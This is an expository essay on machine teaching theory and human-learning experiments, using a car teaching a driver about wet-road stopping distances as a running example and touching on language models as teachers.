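Some very large classes of rules are much easier to teach. Suppose a stop is dangerous only when certain conditions hold at once, and the driver has 20 candidate conditions in mind, from rain to a heavy load. That allows 2²⁰ rules, more than a million. If the true conditions are rain, a downhill slope and worn tyres, four examples are enough. A dangerous stop under just those three conditions shows that no others are necessary. Three safe stops, each with only one of the three missing, show that each condition is necessary. For a rule with r conditions, Goldman and Kearns prove that r + 1 examples are sufficient, however many candidates there are.

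Such lessons can be hard to find, though. Each example rules out certain wrong concepts, and the teacher wants the fewest examples that together rule out all of them. This is the *set cover* problem, for which no known method is fast in every case. The teacher can simply keep choosing the example that rules out the most remaining wrong concepts. This lesson is longer than the shortest one by at most a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of concepts. Some concepts can't be taught with any finite number of examples. *Teaching and compressing for low VC-dimension* (2015) describes an infinite class in which this is true of every concept.

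A short lesson may also fail to carry over to new conditions. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) uses set cover to teach an artificial learner what to aim for across several environments, and measures the teaching required by counting both the environments and the pieces of feedback. The method is limited to reducing errors in a known set of environments, because guarantees about unseen ones are very difficult without further assumptions. Likewise, a driver who has practised only on level roads may still be wrong about hills. The number of later decisions a lesson improves therefore depends partly on where it took place.

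### Putting a price on the lesson

Teaching dimension treats a lesson as either complete or not. Zhu instead looks for the data D that minimize the learner's remaining error plus the effort of teaching:

loss(D) + effort(D).

For a learner who follows Bayes' rule, Zhu sets the loss to −log p(θ* | D), where θ* is the truth and p(θ* | D) is the probability the learner gives it after seeing the examples D. The loss is zero if the learner becomes certain of the truth. The effort can include creating and delivering the examples, as well as the learner's work in absorbing them.

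The driver in the earlier example gives 80% to "30 metres" and 20% to "50 metres", and thinks an alarmingly long stop is seven times as likely if the truth is 50 as if it is 30. Suppose the car can find stretches of road where a stop is sure to feel alarming, and each stop carries a penalty of c.

| Alarming stops | Belief in 50 metres | Loss | Total at c = 0.2 | Total at c = 0.5 | Total at c = 1.2 |
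|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 1.61 | 1.61 | 1.61 | 1.61 |
| 1 | 64% | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.95 | 1.65 |
| 2 | 92% | 0.08 | 0.48 | 1.08 | 2.48 |
| 3 | 99% | 0.01 | 0.61 | 1.51 | 3.61 |

The best lesson has two stops at the lowest price, one at the middle price and none at the highest. At the highest price, even a car built only to teach would not try to correct the belief, so steering would be the only help available.

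### Why the best lesson exaggerates

The driver might instead consider a whole range of distances. Suppose the driver's belief about the average wet stop is a bell curve centred on μ₀ = 30 metres. Its variance σ₀² is small if the driver is confident. Individual stops vary around the true average θ* = 50 metres with variance σ². After n stops that average x̄, Bayes' rule puts the centre of the driver's belief at

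(μ₀/σ₀² + n·x̄/σ²) / (1/σ₀² + n/σ²).

This is a weighted average of the old belief and the new evidence. The width of the new bell curve depends on the number of stops but not on their lengths. For a given n, the best lesson is therefore the one that moves the centre exactly to θ*. Setting the expression equal to θ* and solving for x̄ gives

x̄ = θ* + (σ²/(nσ₀²))(θ* − μ₀).

The second term is the overshoot needed to offset the old belief. If σ² = σ₀², the driver gives the old belief as much weight as one stop. To correct the estimate, a single example has to show a stop of 50 + 20 = 70 metres, or four examples have to average 50 + 20/4 = 55. One ordinary stop of 50 metres would only move the driver's estimate to 40, and it would take 19 such stops to bring it within a metre of the truth.

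Zhu also derives the best number of examples when each one carries a penalty of c, n = 1/(2c) − σ²/σ₀². With equal variances and c = 0.1, that is four. When the formula gives zero or less, Zhu concludes that the learner is too stubborn to be worth teaching. But this doesn't follow if the learner starts out badly wrong, because the formula assumes that the examples have cancelled the initial error, and with no examples the error remains. If σ and σ₀ are both 10 metres, a single reading of 70 is worth giving this driver for any c up to about 2.3, whereas the formula gives zero or fewer examples once c reaches 0.5.

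In another of Zhu's examples, three outcomes have true frequencies of 10%, 30% and 60%, but the learner starts out believing that the first is the most common. When there is a penalty for each example used, the best lesson contains ten examples, split 0, 2 and 8, so the learner never sees the first outcome. A representative ten would be split 1, 3 and 6. The distortion comes from keeping the lesson short, since without the penalty Zhu's program uses more than 3,000 examples, in almost exactly the true proportions.

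Whether teaching in this way is honest depends on how the car gets its examples. It could lie by displaying 70 metres after a stop that took 50. It could brake on a greasy downhill stretch where it really does need 70 metres, giving a true reading from an untypical road. It could also search its records for stops that produce the average it needs. If wet stops vary with a standard deviation of 10 metres, about one in 44 takes 70 metres or more, and a log of 100 stops will almost certainly contain four that average 55.

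*Teacher Improves Learning by Selecting a Training Subset* (Ma, Nowak and colleagues, 2018) shows how much a teacher can gain by selecting from genuine data. The learner in the paper has no prior belief and takes an average of the data it is given. With the same standard deviation of 10 metres, the average of 100 random stops would typically be wrong by about 80 centimetres, and the single stop closest to the truth by about 13 centimetres. A teacher who knows the truth therefore does better to show only that stop.

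Every reading in such a lesson is true, so the teacher counts as honest in Zhu and colleagues' sense. But the driver assumes the chosen stops are typical. If the car tells the driver that it picked long stops, a driver who allows for this will no longer estimate 50 metres. Selection can also distort other beliefs. Zhu notes that a lesson of identical examples is likely to contradict the world's real variation, which does no harm in the model because the learner already knows how much variation to expect. A real driver who sees four stops of exactly 55 metres might conclude that all wet stops are alike and leave no margin for a stop that takes 70.

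### Teaching one step at a time

A teacher who can observe the effect of each example has no need to plan the whole lesson in advance. Liu, Dai and colleagues (2017), in *Iterative Machine Teaching*, study a learner that keeps a current estimate w and corrects it a little after every example. The size of the correction depends on a *learning rate* η. For the driver, w is the expected stopping distance, and each reading moves it by a fraction η of the difference between the reading and w. In general,

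new squared error = old squared error + η²T₁ − 2ηT₂.

T₁ is the *difficulty* of the example, which in the driver's case is the squared difference between the reading and the estimate. T₂ is its *usefulness*, which measures how well the correction lines up with the one the learner needs. The teacher picks the example that minimizes η²T₁ − 2ηT₂.

If η = ¼ and a driver's initial estimate is 30 metres, the squared error is 20² = 400. With a reading of 50, T₁ and T₂ are both 400, so the squared error falls to 400 + 25 − 200 = 225 and the estimate moves to 35. With a reading of 70, T₁ is 1,600 and T₂ is 800, so the squared error falls to 400 + 100 − 400 = 100 and the estimate moves to 40. If 70 is the highest reading the driver would believe, the car should show 70, 70 and then 57.5, which moves the estimate to 40, 47.5 and finally 50. With ordinary readings of 50, the driver would need 11 to get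 within a metre of 50.

Liu and colleagues prove that, for suitable learners and a rich enough supply of examples, the number of examples needed grows only with log(1/ε). In their experiments with handwritten digits, the teacher tended to start with easy images and move on to hard ones. On artificial data, a learner given the teacher's chosen examples in random order learned more slowly than one given them in the teacher's order. These learners were all computer programs, which follow their update rule exactly.

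### When the teacher can't see what the learner believes

The ideal teacher in that study can read the learner's estimate directly. A car can't, but it can ask the driver. *Towards Black-box Iterative Machine Teaching* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2017), a follow-up by largely the same group, adds exams to the lessons. If the learner answers with exact numbers, the teacher needs one question for each quantity it wants to recover. A driver who can say "I think we need 30 metres" has only one such quantity to report. Yes-or-no answers, such as whether the car would stop in time from here, carry much less information, so the teacher has to ask many more questions or teach less efficiently. With rough exams, the number of lessons can grow with 1/ε² instead of log(1/ε).

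Under some conditions, the teacher needs only one exam at the start and can then calculate how each example changes the learner. But Liu and colleagues show that if the learner forgets, a teacher who knows only the learner's starting point loses the fast rate, and that regular exams restore it. For a task made up of many actions, *Interactive Teaching Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) has the learner periodically perform the task from each possible starting state. The teacher then demonstrates the task from the state where the learner falls furthest short. A car could similarly record how someone brakes from several speeds and concentrate on the speed where their error is most dangerous.

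Sometimes the teacher doesn't know which beliefs the learner considers possible. Dasgupta, Hsu and colleagues (2019), in *Teaching a black-box learner*, prove that such a teacher can do no better than provide random examples without interacting with the learner. Suppose a driver judges wet roads by a single cue, such as spray, puddles or the sound of the tyres, and the car doesn't know which. If the car knew the cue, two examples just either side of the cut-off would be enough. But two roads with nearly the same puddles may differ greatly in spray, so a pair that teaches the cut-off for one cue may not teach it for another. In the paper's construction, a teacher faced with ten possible cues has to show all 20 available examples.

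Quizzing the learner brings the number of teaching examples back close to the minimum. However, the teacher must test the learner on every available case, so Dasgupta and colleagues consider their algorithm better suited to teaching machines than people. Collecting the information needed for the two-example lesson may take far longer than giving the lesson.

Learners also make reasoning mistakes. In the classic theory, a learner who wrongly decides that an example contradicts the true concept will discard that concept for good. *Teaching and Learning under Deductive Errors* (Telle, Håvardstun and Hernandez-Orallo, 2026) analyses such mistakes. Suppose a driver is choosing between two concepts and has a 20% chance of misjudging whether a demonstration fits each one. The driver ends up with only the true concept if both judgements are right, and the probability of that is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64.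 A clearer demonstration, with a 10% chance of error per judgement, raises this to 0.81.

If the driver sees both demonstrations and keeps whichever concept fits more of them, the probability is 0.8928. But if the driver discards a concept at the first apparent contradiction, the probability falls to about 0.71, which is worse than with the clear demonstration alone. So extra examples can do harm, and an example that is easy to judge may be better than one more informative to a perfect reasoner.

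Telle and colleagues tested this by asking GPT-5-nano, a small language model, which of five primes divided a given number. When they chose numbers for which the model was good at checking each prime separately, its error rate was always below 10%. With other numbers it was often over 50%. Stronger models made almost no mistakes on this task.

### What the teacher has to know

Zhu describes the teacher in this theory as "almost omnipotent". It knows the truth, the learner's starting beliefs and how the learner will react to any set of examples. If faulty sensors give the car a distance of 60 metres, it will calculate a single reading of 90 and teach the driver the wrong figure just as efficiently. If the car misjudges what the driver believed beforehand, its exaggerated readings will leave the driver with the wrong estimate.

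The attention an example requires is also easy to overlook. A glance at a display and an emergency stop each count as one example in the teaching dimension. Zhu's effort term can give them different weights, but someone has to decide how much weight to give a minute of a driver's attention on a wet road in traffic. All the calculations above also assume that the learner takes in every example, but a driver who is watching the car ahead when the reading appears will learn nothing from it.

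## The case for teaching: learners who know that someone is teaching them

The learners in Goldman and Kearns's theory never ask why the teacher chose an example, but people often do. If a host warns a guest about one loose stair, the guest will assume that the other stairs are safe, although the warning doesn't rule out other loose ones. A learner who reasons like this needs fewer examples, but a teacher can mislead them by leaving something out, without showing them anything false.

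### What the teacher would have shown instead

The driver in the earlier example knows that at most one of several road surfaces becomes slippery in the rain, and needs a safe stop on every surface to learn that none does. In general, a concept class like this has n concepts that are each true in a single case, plus an *empty concept* that is false in every case. Teaching the empty concept takes n examples, so with 1,000 surfaces the driver would need 1,000 safe stops.

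Now suppose the driver knows that the car chooses its examples to keep the lesson short. The car demonstrates a safe stop on asphalt and ends the lesson. If cobbles were slippery, the car would have demonstrated a skid on cobbles instead, because that one example would have been enough to complete the lesson. The same reasoning applies to every other surface, so the driver can conclude after one example that none of them is slippery, however many there are.

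Zilles, Lange and colleagues (2008), in *Teaching Dimensions Based on Cooperative Learning*, introduced a measure for learners of this kind, the *recursive teaching dimension* (RTD). Teacher and learner start with the whole class and set aside the concepts that take the fewest examples to teach. They then set aside the easiest of the remaining concepts, counting only the examples needed to distinguish each one from the others that remain, and continue until none is left. The RTD is the largest number of examples needed at any stage. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Quadratic Upper Bound for Recursive Teaching Dimension of Finite VC Classes*, write it as

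RTD(C) = max over t of TD_min(C_t),

where C_t is what remains of the class after t rounds and TD_min(C_t) is the number of examples needed for its easiest concept. With the road surfaces, the first round removes the n concepts with one slippery surface, each of which takes one example. Only the empty concept remains, and it takes no examples because there is nothing left to confuse it with. The RTD is the larger of 1 and 0, which is 1.

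The earlier four-example lesson about rain, a downhill slope and worn tyres also shrinks to one example if teacher and learner set aside the rules with the fewest conditions first. The car demonstrates one dangerous stop under exactly those three conditions. The driver can infer that the slope matters, because otherwise the car would have demonstrated a dangerous stop on a level road. The same reasoning applies to the rain and the tyres.

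Hu and colleagues show that such reductions in the number of examples are widely available. They prove that the RTD is at most a quadratic function of the *VC dimension*, which is the largest number of cases on which the concepts in a class give every possible combination of answers. Learners generally need more random examples when the VC dimension is high. For the road surfaces, the VC dimension is only 1, because no concept gives the answer yes for two of them, but the teaching dimension is n. The RTD, unlike the teaching dimension, can't keep growing while the VC dimension stays fixed.

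All this requires teacher and learner to use the same order. A driver who doesn't know the car's order, or isn't sure the lesson has finished, can't draw these conclusions. Good orders are also hard to find. According to *A Note on Hardness of Computing Recursive Teaching Dimension* (2023), the time needed to compute the RTD grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the class, under a standard assumption. Real drivers won't sort every possible belief before a lesson, so a theory of how people learn from teachers has to assume less.

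### A teacher and a learner who reason about each other

Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, use probabilities instead of a strict order. Their teacher knows that hypothesis h is true and chooses data d according to

P_teacher(d | h) ∝ P_learner(h | d)^α.

The more strongly the data would make the learner believe the truth, the more often the teacher chooses them. The number α sets how strong this preference is. At zero, the teacher picks at random from the true examples, and at very high values picks only the best. Shafto and colleagues set it to 1. The learner applies Bayes' rule, but with the teacher's choice in the place of chance:

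P_learner(h | d) ∝ P_teacher(d | h) P(h).

Each equation depends on the other. One way to solve them is to start with a learner who assumes the examples are random and work out which examples a teacher would choose for that learner. One can then work out what a learner who expects those choices would believe, and repeat both steps until the answers stop changing.

Suppose a driver thinks it equally likely that the car needs 30, 40 or 50 metres to stop. On a test track, the car demonstrates one failed stop, braking from 25, 35 or 45 metres before a cone. If it needs 50 metres, it will fail from all three distances. If it needs 40, it will fail from 25 and 35, and if it needs 30, it will fail only from 25. The table gives the probability of each demonstration for a car that picks at random and for one that follows the teacher's equation.

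| Distance the car needs | Failure from 25 m | Failure from 35 m | Failure from 45 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 100% → 100% | – | – |
| 40 m | 50% → 31% | 50% → 69% | – |
| 50 m | 33% → 11% | 33% → 25% | 33% → 63% |

The calculation for the last row starts with a driver who assumes the car chooses a failure at random. This driver would give "50 metres" a probability of 18% after a failure from 25 metres, 40% after one from 35, and 100% after one from 45. The car chooses in proportion to these numbers, so it picks the failure from 45 metres with probability 1/(0.18 + 0.4 + 1), or 63%.

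Now the driver sees a failure from 35 metres. A driver who assumes the car chose this demonstration at random gives "40 metres" a probability of 60% and "50 metres" 40%. A driver who knows that the car is teaching reasons that it would choose this demonstration 69% of the time if it needed 40 metres, but only 25% of the time if it needed 50, and so gives "40 metres" a probability of 73%. If the car needed 50 metres, it would probably have demonstrated the failure from 45.

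Averaged over the three distances, the driver gives the true one a probability of 50% if the examples are random, 60% if the car chooses them helpfully without the driver knowing, and 66% if the driver knows. With more rounds of reasoning, each failure eventually identifies a single distance, whereas an ordinary learner would often need to see a successful stop as well. But knowing that the car is teaching can also make the driver less accurate. If the car needs 50 metres and happens to demonstrate the failure from 35, a driver who knows gives the true distance a probability of only 27%, instead of 40%.

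### How people choose and read examples

Shafto and colleagues tested their model with a rectangle game played by 73 students. Eighteen of them saw a rectangle on a screen and marked points inside or outside it to help someone else work out where it was. After an adjustment for the area of each region, 87% of the inside points were in the corners and 97% of the outside points were close to the edge. A learner who ignores the teacher's intentions needs six well-placed points, two inside and four outside, to be certain of the rectangle, but a learner who expects points in opposite corners can make a good guess from two.

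The students also played the learner. When a supposed teacher gave them two points inside the rectangle, they drew rectangles with those points in the corners. Another 29 students, who had picked their own points and asked whether each was inside, did not. When one point was inside and the other outside, only students who had already played the teacher put the inside point in a corner. People may therefore need some experience of teaching to learn as much as they can from a teacher.

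One weakness of this comparison is that the 29 students saw different points and also had different beliefs about them. A second experiment separates these two factors. Twenty-eight people looked at 27 lines of varying length and chose three to show someone else what lengths to expect. Nearly half picked one short, one medium and one long line. Another 84 people then saw three lines, either chosen in this way or drawn at random. The experimenters told some of them that a teacher had selected the lines and others that the lines were random, whether or not this was true.

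People who believed a teacher had chosen the lines expected a narrower range of lengths. The range was narrowest when people saw random lines but believed a teacher had chosen them, and widest when they saw a teacher's lines but believed they were random. This makes sense if people expect a teacher to show the extremes. A driver who sees three random stops on a wet road, but thinks the car picked them to show the full range, will expect too little variation and leave too small a margin. A driver who thinks the car's chosen examples are random will merely leave too much room.

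Teachers can also adapt the way they carry out a task. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, asked 60 people to move across a grid to one of three possible goals. Some only had to get there, while others had to show a partner which goal it was. For two of the goals, people could take a path that made their destination clear early on. Those showing a partner took such a path on an average of 1.82 out of three trials, compared with 1.05 for the rest.

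In a second experiment, another 60 people crossed colored tiles, some of which lost them points. Those who were showing took detours over the safe colors and revisited squares 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 times for those who were only doing the task. The detours did not reduce their scores because extra steps carried no penalty, but detours in a car would take time and fuel. A standard program that infers rewards from behavior also learned more from the people who were showing, even though it assumes that the demonstrator is only doing the task. Part of the benefit of teaching therefore reaches learners who don't know they are being taught.

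Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2020), in *Communication in Action*, measured how much learners gain from knowing that someone is teaching them. They showed new participants 464 demonstrations from the tile game and told some of them that the demonstrator was trying to communicate. Watching a demonstrator who really was trying to communicate raised the odds of judging a tile correctly by a factor of 1.5, while being told this raised them by a factor of only 1.14. Yet the two had about the same effect on participants' confidence. An assistant that announces a lesson may therefore make its users more confident without making them much more accurate.

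### When children take silence as evidence

Learners who trust a teacher may also stop looking for things the teacher hasn't mentioned. Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues (2011), in *The double-edged sword of pedagogy*, gave 85 preschool children a toy made of colored pipes. Its four hidden functions were a tube that squeaked, a light, a pad that played music and a mirror. In the lesson condition, an adult told the child "I'm going to show you how my toy works" and demonstrated the squeak. In another condition, the adult did the same but then broke off, saying she had to go and write something down. In a third, she appeared to discover the squeak by accident. The remaining children saw no demonstration. All of them then played with the toy for as long as they liked.

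| What the child saw | Time playing | Different kinds of action | Other functions found (out of 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete lesson | 119 s | 4.00 | 0.72 |
| Interrupted lesson | 180 s | 5.30 | 1.30 |
| Accidental discovery | 133 s | 5.90 | 1.20 |
| No demonstration | 206 s | 6.15 | 1.15 |

The children who had a complete lesson explored least and found the fewest other functions. They also tried fewer kinds of action in the first minute, so stopping sooner doesn't fully explain the result. The comparison with the interrupted lesson is the most informative, because those children saw the same demonstration from the same apparently knowledgeable adult. If the squeak had simply captured the children's attention, interrupting the lesson afterwards should have made little difference.

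Bonawitz and colleagues explain the result with the same theory of teaching. A helpful adult who knew about the light would have demonstrated it, so if a complete lesson leaves it out, that is evidence that there is no light. Suppose a child thinks there is a 50% chance that the toy does something else, and that a helpful adult would show a second function 80% of the time. If the lesson contains only the squeak, either the toy has a second function that the adult didn't show (0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1) or it has no second function (0.5). The chance of another function therefore falls to 0.1 / 0.6, or about 17%. An adult who was interrupted, or who knew nothing about the toy, might have left out the light anyway, so the chance stays at 50% and the toy remains worth exploring.

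A second experiment, with 64 children, tested whether overhearing a lesson has the same effect. Children found an average of 0.50 other functions after being taught directly, 0.75 after overhearing a lesson to another child, 1.31 after overhearing one to an adult, and 1.00 after watching an adult make the toy squeak for her own amusement. A teacher who leaves something out when talking to an adult may assume that the adult already knows it, so a child can infer less from the omission. Bonawitz and colleagues acknowledge that the children may also have paid less attention when the pupil was an adult, though they learned the squeak equally well.

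Whether this narrowing does harm depends on how much the teacher knows and has time to show. A teacher who demonstrates all four functions leaves the learner little to discover. The adult in the experiment deliberately held three back, and an assistant may also hold information back to keep its answer short.

### Lessons an assistant didn't mean to give

Suppose the driver asks how far the car needs to stop and the car answers "50 metres", which is correct for an empty car on a level road. A driver who takes this as the answer to a narrow question learns only that number, but one who takes it as a lesson about stopping in the wet may also conclude that hills and luggage don't matter, because a helpful teacher would have mentioned them. Likewise, if the doctor in Guan and colleagues' example thought the program was teaching, they might conclude from its silence about oxygen readings that oxygen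 is irrelevant.

The interrupted lesson suggests that an assistant could say where its answer stops, for instance by adding "that's for a level road, and I haven't considered your load". The driver would then have no reason to take the omission of hills as evidence that they don't matter, although Bonawitz and colleagues tested an interruption, not a spoken disclaimer. They also suggest delaying the lesson until the learner has had a chance to explore, which is reasonable with a toy but much less so with a car on a wet motorway.

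Users who don't realize that they are being taught have the opposite problem. If the car picks its shortest, most typical and longest wet stops, a driver who thinks they are random will expect more variation than there is. The car could prevent this by explaining in one sentence how it chose them. That explanation would spoil the exaggerated lessons in Zhu's theory, but the savings in Shafto and colleagues' model require the driver to know that someone chose the examples. An assistant that is open about its teaching can therefore aim for these savings but can't use the exaggeration.

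### Language models as teachers

To teach as Shafto and colleagues describe, an assistant must work out what the learner currently believes. Ross and Andreas (2024), in *Toward In-Context Teaching*, tested this in fraction arithmetic, English word forms and mathematical functions, with students whose misconceptions the teacher didn't know. They compared language models with their own program, AToM. With simulated students, AToM did better than the language models and standard Bayesian teaching. With human learners, both AToM and the language models did better than randomly chosen examples.

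*Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?* (Harootonian, Ho and colleagues, 2026) examines how language models decide what to teach. In each round, the model saw a network of points with different rewards and the route a learner had taken through it. The learner knew only some of the links between points, and the model could reveal one link. A good teacher works out from the route which links the learner doesn't know and reveals the one that would most improve the next route. A simpler rule is to reveal the link between the most valuable points, whether or not the learner already knows it.

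People who had done this task before fell into two groups, one that reasoned about the learner and one that relied on rules of thumb. Most of the language models resembled the first group, and their choices best matched those of a teacher who infers what the learner doesn't know. Harootonian and colleagues then asked the models to begin by marking three links the learner probably didn't know. The same exercise had improved people's teaching, even after it ended. The models marked sensible links, but their teaching did not reliably improve and sometimes got worse. The study used models such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have since surpassed.

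The learner in this task was a simple program that added the new link to its existing information and planned again. It inferred nothing from the teacher's choice of link, so the results don't show what a person would infer from a language model's omissions. In *Teaching Recombinable Motifs Through Simple Examples* (2025), people had to recover the patterns from which longer sequences were built. They did better when teachers used simpler sequences, as the theory of Shafto and colleagues predicts, but they learned more from human teachers than from examples generated by a model based on the theory, which is some reason for caution about replacing human teachers with such a model.

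## How well optimised teaching works on people

In most experiments on machine-selected lessons, people see a series of examples chosen by a program, guess the category of each and then learn the right answer. Afterwards they classify new examples without feedback. This test measures unassisted performance, but usually only minutes after the lesson, whereas a driver has to remember the true stopping distance until the next time the road is wet.

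### Choosing images to learn from

In *Near-Optimally Teaching the Crowd to Classify*, Singla, Bogunovic and colleagues (2014) recruited workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. They taught 780 people to tell two invented insect species apart, 300 to distinguish butterflies from moths and 520 to recognize an endangered woodpecker.

Unlike Goldman and Kearns's learner, the one that Singla and colleagues assume doesn't drop a contradicted rule for good. It sticks to one rule until an example contradicts it, then jumps at random to another, with a preference for rules that have fitted the examples so far. A contradicted rule keeps this fraction of its weight:

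1/(1 + exp(α|h(x)|)).

Here |h(x)| is how confidently the rule gave the wrong answer, and α sets how much a contradiction counts. For the driver who gives 80% to "30 metres" and 20% to "50 metres", suppose that confidence is the distance from a rule's cut-off in tens of metres. With α = 2, the value in the study, a failed stop from 31 metres leaves the false rule with 45% of its weight, so the true one rises only to 36%. A failed stop from 40 metres leaves the false rule with 12% of its weight, and the true one rises to 68%. In the classical theory, either stop would have ruled out the false rule.

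The program also needs a list of the wrong rules people are likely to hold. For the butterfly task, Singla and colleagues had 60 other workers label 160 images and inferred a rule for each worker. Some workers consistently mistook certain moths for butterflies. The program then built its lesson one image at a time, always adding the one expected to do most to move learners away from inaccurate rules. These lessons went from easy images to hard ones, while lessons designed for the classical learner began with hard ones.

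Workers who had these lessons classified new images better than workers who had none. The p-value, the probability of a difference this large arising by chance, was below 0.001 for the insects and woodpeckers and 0.01 for the butterflies. Their advantage over workers taught with randomly chosen images was less certain, with p-values of 0.05 for the insects and 0.07 for the woodpeckers. Singla and colleagues give no p-value for this second comparison for the butterflies, and they plot the error rates without listing them.

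Mac Aodha, Su and colleagues (2018), in *Teaching Categories to Human Learners with Visual Explanations*, added explanations to this method. After each guess, the screen alternated between the image and a version that highlighted the regions most relevant to the right answer. About 40 people took each version of each lesson, which had 20 images, and then classified 20 new ones. Their average accuracy on the new images was as follows:

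| Task | Random images | Random images, explained | Selected images | Selected images, explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five butterfly species | 65.2% | 67.3% | 65.0% | 68.3% |
| Three types of eye scan | 51.1% | 62.6% | 64.6% | 72.4% |
| Three Chinese characters | 47.1% | 58.9% | 51.9% | 46.4% |

Explanations improved the random lessons on all three tasks. Selecting the images helped a lot with the eye scans, made little difference with the butterflies and, when combined with explanations, lowered scores on the Chinese characters. With explanations, people averaged 62.9% across the three tasks after random images and 62.4% after selected ones. If this holds for driving, a car might help its driver more by explaining why a stop took 50 metres than by searching for the perfect stop to demonstrate.

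The selected lesson probably failed with the Chinese characters because its fourth image was a badly atypical example of the character that learners had just seen, and most of them got it wrong. Everyone given that lesson saw the same images in the same order, whereas the random lessons differed from person to person. The program had used a neural network to measure how alike the characters looked. When Mac Aodha and colleagues replaced this measure with similarity ratings from people, and set by hand how easy each explanation was to interpret, accuracy rose to 65.4%. That was higher than with the random lesson, but they made these changes after seeing what had gone wrong.

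### Lessons for people who forget

The two-example lesson, with stops only a metre apart, suits a learner with perfect memory, but a person who later confuses the two stops has learned almost nothing from it. In *Optimal Teaching for Limited-Capacity Human Learners*, Patil, Zhu and colleagues (2014) tested how far a lesson should allow for imperfect memory. Their 600 participants learned to sort horizontal lines into two categories by length.

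In the learner model, people classify a new line by comparing it with the lines they remember. The probability that they put it in the longer category is

(b + S_long)^γ / ((b + S_long)^γ + (b + S_short)^γ).

S_long and S_short are the line's total similarity to the remembered examples of each category, and b stands for irrelevant memories. The exponent γ reflects how much of their memory people consult. If b + S is 10% larger for the longer category, the learner picks that category 61% of the time at γ = 4.8, a value that fitted earlier data from people, and 99% of the time at γ = 48.

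Patil and colleagues compared four lessons of 20 lines each. One had two clumps of lines far from the boundary between the categories, one had two clumps close to it, one spread the lines out evenly and one drew them at random. The model's predicted error rates on the test were:

| Lesson | Limited memory | Ample memory |
|---|---|---|
| Clumps far from the boundary | 24.5% | 21.6% |
| Lines spread out evenly | 26.1% | 21.6% |
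| Clumps near the boundary | 39.7% | 21.6% |
| Random lines | 33.2% | 26.2% |

People did best with the lesson designed for a limited memory, which clumped its examples far from the boundary. A driver should therefore see failed stops from well under 50 metres and successful ones from well over it. However, the evenly spread lesson resembles one that psychologists had already designed by hand. In the model, it achieves 7.1 of the 8.7 percentage points that the best lesson gains over random lines, so simply following the advice to use clear examples would have been nearly as good as solving the optimization problem.

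Another program adapts to each person's memory. In *Unlearn What You Have Learned*, Zhou, Nelakurthi and He (2018) first asked people to put a shuffled set of pictures back in order. They assumed that, for someone who could reorder n pictures on average, each later example multiplies an earlier example's influence by 1 − 1/n. For n = 5, the influence falls to about a third after five more examples. The program repeated images when necessary and gave people with longer memories longer lessons.

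Zhou and colleagues taught 58 graduate students to tell wild animals from domestic ones, 30 with cats and 28 with members of the dog family. They compared four ways of choosing the lesson images, including random choice and their own method. They measured gain as a person's accuracy on 100 test images minus their accuracy during the lesson. Their method had the largest gain on both tasks and the only positive gain with cats. But each method had only about seven people per task, and the measure is questionable because a method can score well by choosing difficult images for the lesson.

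### When to ask and when to show

A teaching program that can't directly observe what a learner believes has to choose whether to test for it. *Faster Teaching via POMDP Planning* (Rafferty et al., 2016) treats this as a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), a sequential decision problem with a hidden state, which here is the learner's knowledge. The program assigns probabilities to the possible states of that knowledge, updates them after each response and uses them to plan its next steps.

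Suppose a car is teaching a driver who brakes too late, either because they don't notice that the road is wet or because they think rain makes no difference. Each error needs its own four-minute lesson, and a one-minute quiz would reveal which error it is. If both are equally likely, guessing takes six minutes on average, because half the time the car must give both lessons. Giving the quiz first takes five minutes. The quiz saves time on average whenever the car's best guess has more than a one in four chance of being wrong.

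Rafferty and colleagues found in two concept-learning tasks that people could learn faster from such plans than from a baseline. They also examined how the plans change under different assumptions about the learner. Brückner and Nioche (2020), in *[Re] Faster Teaching via POMDP Planning*, later replicated part of the model.

### Words for early readers

English spelling suits machine-selected lessons because children can practise only some words and must work out the rest. In *Learning to Read through Machine Teaching*, Sen, Cooper Borkenhagen and colleagues (2020) looked for the best sequence of 10,000 words, roughly what a child meets in 80 early-reader books. There are too many possible sequences to compare one by one, so their program looked for the best probability of showing each word at the start and at the end of the sequence, with the probabilities changing gradually in between.

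The resulting sequences led to more correct pronunciations of new words than random sequences or sequences based on word frequency. But the learner was a small neural network rather than a child. The researchers also could say little about what made a word useful, so a teacher couldn't easily turn the result into advice. *The Words Matter in Early Reading Acquisition* reports on 30,000 simulated learners who practised different sets of words. The review *Bringing the Reading Sciences Into the Classroom* notes that researchers have not yet systematically assessed how the proposed sets of letter-sound rules affect children's reading.

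The best evidence from children concerns the simple principle of varying the words they practise with. Live Science's *Variation May Be Key to Teaching Kids to Read* describes a study of 224 first-graders in Iowa. Some practised with similar words, such as "maid", "mad", "paid" and "pad", which teachers often use so that children notice the vowels. Others practised with more varied words, such as "bait", "sad", "hair" and "gap". *Word Variety Helps Early Learners* (Schaffhauser, 2013) reports that the children given varied words learned better and could apply what they had learned to new words. The researchers chose variety because of a theory about learning and did not search for the best possible list.

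### Learning how people learn

All the programs so far start from an assumed rule for how people learn. Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning*, estimate the rule from the behavior of novices. They treat learning as a *dynamical system*, in which some quantity changes over time according to a fixed rule. The quantity is the person's internal model θ, such as their idea of how strongly a robot responds to commands:

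θ_(t+1) = f(θ₀, what the person has seen and done so far).

Nobody can observe θ, but a person's actions reveal it. Suppose a driver wants to slow down by 6 metres per second and believes each unit of pressure on the brake pedal takes off 1. On the wet road it takes off only 0.6, so the driver presses 6 units and slows by 3.6. Next time the driver presses 8 units, which fits a belief that each unit takes off 0.75. The third time, the driver presses about 9, which implies a belief of 0.66. From these three attempts, one can infer that the driver corrects about five eighths of the remaining error each time.

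Tian and colleagues look for the learning rule f and starting belief θ₀ that make the recorded actions most probable. This is difficult because the person's belief changes at every step, and for each new belief the program has to solve a planning problem to work out what someone who held it would do. Repeating this for thousands of possible learning rules would take far too long.

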